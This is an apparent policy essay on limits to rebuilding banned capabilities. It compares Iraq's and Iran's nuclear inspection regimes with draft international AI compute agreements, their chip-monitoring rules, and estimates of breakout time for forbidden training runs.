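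In October 1991 the UN Security Council approved plans for ongoing monitoring of Iraq in Resolution 715, which was binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The plans had no end date, so they avoided the gap in the Versailles system. Inspectors could visit any site without notice, and Iraq had to declare equipment with both civilian and military uses. Iraq refused to accept the plans until November 1993. Cameras and sensors were in place by late 1994, and from 1996 Iraq and its suppliers had to report sales of dual-use equipment, so inspectors could compare the two sets of reports.

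In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons that it had hidden from the inspectors and kept few records, so it spent years unable to prove that the weapons were gone. It also concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995, which made its other denials harder to believe.

Iraq's incentives to cooperate were also weak. Under Resolution 687, the embargo on Iraqi oil was to end once Iraq had disarmed, but American officials indicated in the 1990s that they would keep sanctions in place as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring at the end of October. The inspectors left on December 16, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. They did not return until November 2002.

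### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for banned weapons. Its main report, published in 2004, found no stockpiles, only some chemical shells left over from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and given up its biological programme by 1996. It also concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart that programme had steadily decayed afterwards.

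The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume work on banned weapons once sanctions ended. It found no written plan, and inferred his intention largely from what his associates said. Iraq had no chemical weapons programme, but Charles Duelfer, who led the group, judged that by 2003 its chemical industry could have made mustard gas within months and nerve agents within a year or two.

The clearest case of rebuilding involved missiles. Resolution 687 allowed Iraq to have missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres, so Iraq kept its rocket engineers, workshops and test stands. This preserved its capacity to develop a forbidden missile with a slightly longer range, the Al Samoud 2, while the inspectors were away. The missile flew as far as 183 kilometres in tests. The inspectors stopped the programme soon after they returned. They ruled the missile illegal in February 2003, and Iraq had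 destroyed about 70 of them under supervision by the time the invasion began.

The main ban therefore held for twelve years, including four without inspectors. Sanctions and the threat of force were probably the main reasons it held in those four years. But nobody outside Iraq could confirm that it was holding, and the American and British governments argued that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons. Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried about looking weak to Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about whether Iraq still had them.

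### What Iran gave up in 2015

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90. Enrichment plants raise the share with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called cascades. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but by 2015 it had nearly 20,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of enriched uranium.

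In July 2015 Iran agreed to limits with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In return, they lifted nuclear-related sanctions. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) and took practical effect in January 2016. Its main limits had different lifetimes:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
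|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 5,060, all of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all production | 25 years |

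Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed at Fordow, either idle or set aside for making medical and industrial isotopes. Iran was allowed to store the remaining 13,000 or so instead of destroying them. It moved them, with their pipework, to a hall at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored them continuously.

The store also supplied spare parts. Once inspectors confirmed that a centrifuge had failed, Iran could replace it with a stored one of the same type. Iran could make new IR-1s only if the store fell to 500 machines, and then no faster than machines were breaking on average. These rules let Iran keep its plant running without a working centrifuge factory and made it hard to use repairs as a cover for expansion.

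The deal also covered production. Iran had to declare the machines that shaped rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside centrifuges, and accept monitoring of those machines. Researchers could design new centrifuges on computers, but for ten years they needed a joint commission's approval to build a prototype for mechanical testing.

The rules for plutonium, the other route to a bomb, were stricter. Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel that would have held the fuel, and fill its openings with concrete. It could then rebuild the reactor to a design that would not normally produce weapons-grade plutonium. It had to send the spent fuel abroad, and for 15 years it could not build a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel.

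### How the limits produced a one-year breakout time

American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, was two or three months before the deal and at least a year under it. Building a working weapon would have taken longer.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), so a rough estimate is

breakout time ≈ SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

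An IR-1 produces about 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them produce about 4,500. One bomb takes about 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, by the IAEA's yardstick. The work this requires depends heavily on the starting material:

| Starting material | SWU for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,000 | 13 months |
| 300 kg at 3.67 percent, then natural uranium | 4,200 | 11 months |
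| Unlimited uranium at 3.67 percent | 1,500 | 4 months |
| Unlimited uranium at 60 percent | 60 | 5 days |

These figures are approximate and leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades, which is why 11 months is close to the official estimate. They show why the deal capped uranium as well as centrifuges. With a large stock at 3.67 percent, Iran would already have done more than two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb. But making a bomb entirely from that stock would have required about 1,240 kilograms of hexafluoride, four times the cap.

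Iran could reach the stock limit quickly through lawful production. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that 5,060 centrifuges would make 1,400 to 2,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a year, enough to reach the 300-kilogram limit in two or three months. Iran therefore had to keep selling uranium abroad or diluting it. Because it had to do this continually, inspectors could notice a change of policy within weeks.

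Critics thought a year was optimistic, because Iran could also reinstall its stored centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, calculated that breakout might take about seven months if Iran quickly reinstalled its roughly 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges, which are several times as productive as IR-1s.

The estimate also applied only for a limited time. From the end of year eight, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, at first without rotors. After 15 years it could enrich again at Fordow and other declared sites, including with advanced centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero around years 13 to 15. The deal thus restricted Iran's rebuilding for set periods rather than permanently, in the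 hope that relations would improve or inspectors would gain confidence in the meantime.

### Snapback

Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore sanctions against Iran, so the negotiators made the old sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A participant in the deal that believed another was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Council, which then had 30 days to adopt such a resolution. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing it, and Russia and China could not stop this. The mechanism became known as snapback.

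The participants first had to go through a dispute process of up to about 35 days, so a response could take 65 days, or longer if they agreed to extend the process. Sixty-five days was well within a one-year breakout time. But snapback was all or nothing, and Iran had stated in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing the deal "in whole or in part". Using snapback over a small breach could therefore have ended every other limit too.

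### Iran's expansion after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, and had restored American sanctions by November. Iran stayed within its main limits for another year. It then exceeded them in stages, arguing that the deal allowed it to scale back its commitments in response to the sanctions. The European parties rejected this argument.

In July 2019 inspectors confirmed that Iran had exceeded the cap on its uranium stockpile and, a week later, that it had enriched uranium above the 3.67 percent limit. By the end of that year, Iran had brought some of its stored advanced centrifuges back into use and resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent in April. The IAEA's quarterly reports give the following amounts by weight of uranium, measured the same way as the cap of 202.8 kilograms.

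| IAEA figure | All enriched uranium (kg) | Of which enriched up to 60 percent (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 174 | 0 |
| November 2019 | 372 | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 0 |
| November 2021 | 2,490 | 18 |
| November 2022 | 3,674 | 62 |
| November 2023 | 4,487 | 128 |
| November 2024 | 6,604 | 182 |
| June 13, 2025 (estimate) | 9,875 | 441 |

The total hardly changed between late 2020 and late 2021, but the danger grew because Iran was enriching the material to higher levels. By February 2023, a 65-day response was far too slow. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that month that breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days.

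Detection had worked well, at least for declared uranium, with inspectors reporting each step within days or weeks. But in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring under the deal, including monitoring that should have lasted 20 years and had lasted only five. After that, the IAEA could no longer account for all new centrifuges and rotors.

The response was the weaker part. The United States had already restored its own sanctions, so it had little left to threaten Iran with. When it tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, most Council members replied that it had lost that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany still had the right, but for five years they preferred to negotiate.

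### Strikes and the return of UN sanctions

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

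The attacks also ended most inspections. The IAEA had been inspecting Iranian sites almost daily beforehand, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

In late August the three European governments triggered the snapback mechanism, which would have expired in October. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, they had asked Iran to talk directly to the United States, resume full cooperation with inspectors and clarify what had happened to its uranium, and Iran had done none of these. UN sanctions returned at the end of September. The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China opposed the sanctions and could not block them, though both denied that the return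 was lawful. The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. An agreement on new inspection procedures, signed in Cairo earlier in September, led to some visits to undamaged sites, but Iran declared it void in November.

### Iran in 2026

A satellite image from January 2026 shows a new roof over a destroyed building at the Natanz nuclear site, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). The roof could be a sign of reconstruction, or it could only be there to hide an attempt to recover equipment.

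The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28. The heaviest fighting ended in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the war (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). They have not agreed on nuclear limits. In October Vice President Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity but, as Murphy notes, did not define the term.

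In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the move, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA wrote in a November 13 report that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material. The agency doesn't know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether the plant contains uranium, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

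Iran's 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. No verified evidence shows that Iran has used the lack of inspections to move towards a bomb, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. Iran has let inspectors visit its power plant at Bushehr but not the bombed sites. On November 29 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while the agency refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

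### Storage or destruction

Storing the centrifuges made the 2015 deal easier to reach but also easier to undo. Iran could tell its public that it had not permanently dismantled anything. Within months of abandoning the limits, it was running stored advanced centrifuges again, but it did not reactivate the vessel from Arak, which had been filled with concrete.

Yet destroying the stored machines might have gained less time than this suggests. Most of Iran's enrichment capacity in 2025 came from advanced centrifuges, many of them built after 2019. To slow that growth much, the deal would have had to remove the workshops, and Iran was unlikely to agree. Destruction might also have missed some equipment, as it did in Syria. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's nuclear chief, said that Iran had secretly bought duplicates of the Arak tubes before filling the originals with concrete. Iran still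 had not completed a reactor at Arak when Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

Removing the uranium was probably the most useful measure. Iran cut its stock by about 98 percent, mostly by shipping it to Russia, and inspectors could confirm what was left. The bombing did more damage to buildings and centrifuges but left other countries uncertain about the uranium. Ephraim Asculai, a former Israeli nuclear official, thinks the strikes may have gained only two or three years, because Iran still has the staff, the knowledge and most of the equipment (Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*). Nobody can test his guess without inspections.

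### Consent or imposition

Imposed bans can last if someone keeps enforcing them. Iraq's ban lasted, but enforcement involved sanctions that caused severe hardship for civilians, repeated air strikes, and finally a war over weapons that did not exist. Germany was much stronger than Iraq, and the victors lost interest in enforcing its ban within a decade. Both governments treated the terms as a humiliation to escape and hid things from inspectors from the start.

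Inspectors got better information in Iran because it had consented to the limits. Iran accepted more intrusive monitoring than Germany or Iraq had at first, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying before the American withdrawal. But because the arrangement depended on consent, each side could withdraw what it had offered. Once the United States had restored sanctions, Iran had lost most of what it received for its restraint, and it could respond quickly because it had kept centrifuges in storage.

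Consent is also the only realistic basis for an AI agreement between the United States and China, since neither could impose terms on the other. The Iranian deal suggests that such an agreement would need both rules on rebuilding and benefits that one government could not easily cancel. The negotiators in Vienna spent months on limiting centrifuge numbers and replacement rates, but they had no comparable way to bind the next American president.

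## What do draft AI agreements say about rebuilding?

The 2015 nuclear deal had precise rules for replacing Iran's failed centrifuges. None of the best-known draft AI agreements covers chips in as much detail. MIRI's November 2025 draft comes closest, with strict rules on where chips are kept and who may move them, but it has only one paragraph on how many the world should make. The other drafts deal mostly with training runs and would do much less to stop a party from accumulating hardware.

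### Thresholds for new and old models

Scher and colleagues limit the size of training runs, not the size of a country's chip stock:

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | The developer needs no approval. |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and estimated FLOP beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No one may carry it out. |
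| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | No one may carry it out, even on a model older than the agreement. |

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a little below the frontier of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin below the frontier because they expect better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same computing power. Approved runs may use only techniques on a list that the agreement's technical body keeps, so that developers cannot make up for lost computing power with new methods.

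The limit on post-training is meant to keep people from regaining capability without a large training run. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. They had published many of these for anyone to download, so it would be impossible to recall them all under a treaty. Without the limit, someone could improve one of these models with a run small enough to be lawful for a new model. The draft therefore counts any further training of an old model as post-training and caps it at a tenth of the compute allowed for a new model.

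The definitions cap each training run but don't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could try to train a model in a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each, reaching a total of almost 10²⁴ without needing approval. Inspectors at a monitored site should notice this, and it would clearly go against the draft's purpose, but a sentence adding up all training on a model would remove the ambiguity. The draft is stricter about number formats, counting an 8-bit operation as a full operation so that a developer gains nothing by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

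### Bringing chips into monitored sites

The hardware rules apply to covered chip clusters, which are linked sets of AI chips that exceed either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the total for 16 H100s). Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. Because of this last test, a developer who spreads a training run over several buildings with slow connections still has a covered cluster.

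Each state would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are once inspectors had equipped them for monitoring, while the owners of small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely.

Several rules then make it hard to build up chips unnoticed:

- Each state gives the technical body a register of its clusters, with the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
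- Nobody may move AI chips, at home or abroad, without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Emergency moves are the exception.
- States may not split clusters to get below the line or rotate unmonitored chips among sites to defeat monitoring.
- Broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may salvage their parts without permission.

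Under these rules, switched-off chips in a warehouse would stay on the register, whereas New START did not count stored warheads. But the register only records how many chips a party has, so a party that added 100,000 chips would comply with the draft as long as it reported them on time.

The ban on splitting will be hard to apply because it depends on purpose. A company that divides 64 H100s among four unconnected offices to avoid inspection violates it, but one that buys 16 for each office because its teams want their own machines does not. An inspector would need emails or witnesses to tell the two cases apart.

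### The argument over sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen mainly because of how long a prohibited run would take. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small experiments but would find a prohibited run impractical. The limit also leaves ordinary people unaffected, since hardly any individual owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

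Critics can object that nobody could enforce such a low threshold, since, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, searches fail first at small hidden sites. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which suggests how many chips might be missing from official records at the start.

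Their appendix has a more patient timetable than the 120 days in the draft's text:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets closely follow the training times. If an owner started a prohibited run on the day the agreement took effect, inspectors would reach the cluster at about the time the run finished. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves almost no room for a late discovery. The targets also conflict with the draft's deadline. A state that met every target in the appendix could still be in breach on day 121, because it would not yet have found its smallest clusters. Negotiators would do better to write the staged dates into the agreement, so that a state acting in good faith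 is not in breach for following them.

A higher threshold would be easier to enforce but much less safe. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, an unmonitored cluster just below it could complete a prohibited training run in 12 days.

Even a limit of 16 H100-equivalents may soon be too high. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection, to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, according to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, so after four years some home computers would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body lower the limit, perhaps to eight, but the limit can last only as long as their restrictions on algorithm research hold.

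Other objections are that the limit would affect people who have no interest in superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that a well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s, so a somewhat larger laboratory would have to move its chips to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden because many researchers already rent remote computers. The limit also covers every supercomputer, including those of armies and intelligence agencies. The draft would allow less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites, which makes the agreement easier to accept but gives a government that wants to cheat an obvious place to do it.

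Scher and colleagues argue that small clusters are worth finding even though newly produced chips will soon far outnumber the chips in them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. This is right for a fixed limit on FLOP. A hundred hidden clusters of sixteen chips each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if their owner could link them efficiently, however many monitored chips the rest of the world had.

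The draft's production rules should shrink this problem over time. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared cluster. If they did this strictly, the only unmonitored chips would be those sold before the agreement, and most would wear out or become obsolete within several years. The search for small clusters would then be large but temporary, provided nobody set up a secret factory.

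### Watching the factories

Monitoring would run from the manufacture of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly. If the technical body cannot track a plant's output, or has not yet started tracking it, the plant must stop making AI chips until acceptable measures are in place. A government that delayed inspections would therefore lose production in the meantime. Iraq faced no such penalty when it took two years to accept ongoing monitoring in the 1990s.

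The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips than about the chips themselves:

| Sale or transfer | AI chips | Machines for making AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Within a member state or between members | Normally approved, and tracked | Only if the whole executive council agrees |
| To a non-member | Normally refused | Normally refused |

Before approving machines, the council would assess the risk that the recipient would divert them or leave the agreement. The notes to a parallel treaty text, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explain why. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can make them for many. A state could join, build its own supply chain with the other members' help, and then withdraw, able to make as many chips as it wanted.

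The executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto the other's equipment purchases, even from domestic suppliers. China already faces American controls on such machines and would gain similar control over American factories' purchases. This is a real concession by both sides and probably the strongest barrier to rebuilding in any of the drafts. But the rule covers only sales and transfers, so a company that built machines for its own use might argue that the rule didn't apply. It also wouldn't stop an existing factory from running more shifts or switching from phone chips to AI chips.

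Only one paragraph deals with quantity. It allows the executive council to cap the world's annual production to prevent a stockpile that would shorten breakout time after a withdrawal, while leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". This is the closest the drafts come to a replacement rule, but it has two weaknesses.

The council does not have to set a limit, and it can set one only by consensus. A government that wanted to stockpile chips could veto the limit meant to prevent it. The Washington powers avoided this problem by agreeing on tonnage before they signed. Negotiators could do the same by writing an initial limit into the agreement and requiring consensus to raise it.

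The other is that "modest" is not defined by a number. If the world's stock of chips grew by 10 percent a year after replacements, it would double in a little over seven years. At 20 percent, it would double in less than four. Either rate could seem modest in an industry used to much faster growth. A worldwide total would also leave open how the two countries divided the new chips, which is what each would care about most.

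The draft is weakest on factories that stop making AI chips. The technical body would oversee a plant's decommissioning or conversion, and monitoring would end if the work was satisfactory. The Chemical Weapons Convention kept converted plants open to inspectors for ten years and required that they be no easier to convert to weapons production than an ordinary plant. A chip factory converted to make phone processors would keep most of its machines and staff, so it needs such rules at least as much as a converted chemical weapons plant does.

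### The seven questions

A rule that permits some rebuilding has to settle seven points, from repairs to production capacity. MIRI's draft deals with them unevenly:

| Question | What the draft provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A broken chip still counts, so repairing it adds nothing to the total. | Implied |
| Replacement because of age | A production limit should leave room for it. The draft has no minimum age and no exchange of old chips for new. | Mostly missing |
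| Accidental loss | A lost chip counts until the technical body certifies its destruction, so the owner would need to show the remains. | Implied |
| Improvement | The draft restricts research on better chips but does not bar the purchase of faster existing ones. | Partly explicit |
| Conversion | Inference chips count as AI chips, so converting a chip does not remove it from the register. Monitoring of a converted factory ends. | Explicit for chips, weak for factories |
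| Transfers | Every transfer needs notice and approval, and non-members can normally expect a refusal. | Explicit |
| Production capacity | New machines need consensus, and the council may limit output. | Explicit but partly optional |

Most of the gaps exist because the draft sets no limit on the number of monitored chips, which leaves little need for a replacement rule. A country that goes from one million declared chips to five million has not rebuilt anything it had promised to give up. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors and on a withdrawal clause that would oblige a departing state to hand over or disable its clusters.

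The choice is defensible while inspectors are present. But a country could comply fully and still have far more computing power in the tenth year of the agreement than in the first. The restrictions on chip design would slow this growth but not stop it, since an owner could still replace H100s with any faster model already on the market. The optional production limit is therefore important, even though it comes at the end of a long article. MIRI leaves the limit out of the 2026 summary, which is much shorter than the draft but repeats the FLOP thresholds and the sixteen-chip line.

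### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti (2023) drafted with Akash Wasil, is an earlier treaty text with an even simpler design. It would also prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would require governments to regulate those trained with more than 10²¹.

Miotti's treaty bans developing, possessing or using systems above the upper threshold. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, took more than ten times the permitted computing power, so OpenAI would have had to give it up. The treaty therefore implies a duty to dispose of such models, and it continues to ban remaking them. But it sets no deadline or procedure for deleting a model, and an owner could keep a hidden copy on a few disks. MIRI's draft also bans the training runs needed to remake such models, but it doesn't require owners to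 dispose of existing ones.

The treaty requires much less on hardware. States must report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips to international authorities. The text does not define "large", so one government might report clusters of 1,000 chips and another only those of 100,000. The treaty does not limit stocks or production, and it has no rule on replacing, splitting or transferring chips. Governments would negotiate an inspection agency later.

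The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that few of its operations count. Drafters could fix this easily, but it shows how a party might use a definition to get back above a limit.

The treaty accounts for better algorithms by having its members review the prohibition threshold at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it over time. At the threefold annual rate, capability at a fixed threshold would rise threefold between annual meetings. Reviews every two months would reduce this rise to about 20 percent. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the compute governance researchers Heim and Koessler favour revisions about that often.

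Another useful provision would require each state to prepare and regularly test a plan to detect and stop a dangerous training run quickly. This could shorten the response to a breakout by days or weeks, though it would not make breakout itself take longer.

### A conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found compute thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would require strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

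This is a conditional activity limit. Its advantage over a fixed ban is that governments don't have to agree in advance that a certain size of model is too dangerous. But unless a separate rule limited purchases, a company could spend the pause buying chips and collecting data, then resume with more of both. The longer the institutes took to decide, the more the company could accumulate. A pause order could prevent this by also freezing the company's computing capacity, or at least requiring it to report new purchases.

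### Pacing by percentages

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a proposal for American regulation in August 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is tentative, since the group put it together in about a week, and it is not a treaty. It has four main options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for serving outside customers and for published safety research
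- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate

None of these restricts the number of chips. The suggested minimums are 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. A company with one million H100-equivalents could use 50,000 for that purpose. If it expanded to four million, it could use 200,000 without changing its percentages. To keep the figure at 50,000, the government would have to raise the combined minimum from 95 to 98.75 percent. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities and adjusting the shares accordingly, so a regulator could correct for growth. But each correction would be a new political decision, and the companies would have good reason to resist it.

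The nine-month rule, by contrast, delays research progress without capping it. Each new model becomes available for research once it is old enough, so the permitted level rises automatically.

The proposal deals more with accumulation during a pause than the treaty drafts do. The group notes that companies could generate training data early and save it, and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. For the system of minimum shares, it therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Otherwise a company could have a friendly customer produce the data and send it back. Similar rules would suit an international agreement, since a stored dataset, like a stored warhead, can make rebuilding much faster.

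The group thinks a quick international pause without preparation might require each country to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips. With preparation, governments could refit chips to run only existing models. The proposal does not specify how long it must take to reverse the refit, though that would determine how much security the refit provides.

The group also identifies the main danger of limiting training while chips accumulate. Over the years of an international agreement, a great deal of computing power could build up that nobody may use to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could start using all of it to improve AI at once. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder" and says it is why one of its earlier plans included "mutually assured compute destruction". A known end date could have a similar effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*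 points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a larger effort, and the parties might have to tighten the limits just to offset this.

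## How fast could a party get back above an AI limit?

If an agreement collapsed after years of stockpiling, the other parties' time to react would depend on what the breaking party still lacked. With a large cluster already in service, it could finish a forbidden training run within hours. If it had scrapped its chips, it would probably need months to replace them, provided factories kept selling them. Capability can also return without new chips, because algorithms improve while the cap stays the same.

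### Training on chips a party already has

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

A chip's utilisation is the share of its rated speed that it achieves in practice. This is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so each chip would do about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

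| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 300,000 | 56 minutes | 19 days |
| 1.7 million | 10 minutes | 3.4 days |

The smaller run is the most that MIRI's draft would allow. The larger is about the size of the run used to train xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run, though companies disclose little about their newest models. The last row assumes the use of all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI could not train that fast in practice, because it rents chips at many sites and cannot link them all efficiently.

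Less favourable assumptions don't change the conclusion much. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, every run takes two and a half times as long, so 100,000 chips would take 7 hours to complete the smaller run and 146 days to complete the larger.

An agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but leaves 100,000 chips in service therefore gives the other parties almost no breakout time. A data centre that serves AI models to customers in the morning could complete a forbidden run by the afternoon. In the earlier hypothetical case, the other parties needed nine months to detect and respond to a violation. In that time, 100,000 chips could carry out about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than two thousand times the limit.

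Fewer chips would mean a longer breakout, but the cut would have to be drastic. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take at least two years only if the agreement left a party no more than about 8,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone had more than 200 times that many at the end of 2025. No country could offer AI services on anything like today's scale with so few, so a stock limit that leaves room for ordinary use will not provide much breakout time by itself.

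Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to gather chips in declared sites where other parties could watch them more easily and disable them if necessary. If a government expelled the inspectors, the other parties would know at once. But they would still need a response that worked within hours or days, such as cutting the power, and few governments would let a rival control the power to their chips.

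A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is not dangerous in itself. MIRI set the limit far below today's frontier models, which it does not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A party that broke the limit would still have to build a dangerous model, and MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computing power that takes. The safety margin may therefore be large, but nobody can measure it. With 100,000 chips, training a dangerous model would take about four months if it required 10²⁷ FLOP and 3.2 years if it required 10²⁸.

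The formula also covers only the final training run. Developers need data, working code and smaller test runs beforehand, and post-training afterwards. These can add months, but a government planning a breakout would do as much preparation as it could while the agreement was still in force.

### Replacing lost chips

A party that has scrapped its chips, or lost them in a fire or a war, must replace them before it can train a large model. How long this takes depends on how many chips it has to replace compared with how many the world produces.

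Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, including about 4 million in the final quarter. Epoch AI finds that the number added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, manufacturers sold about 29 million more that year, for a total of about 49 million. This is plausible given two newer figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which show that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026.

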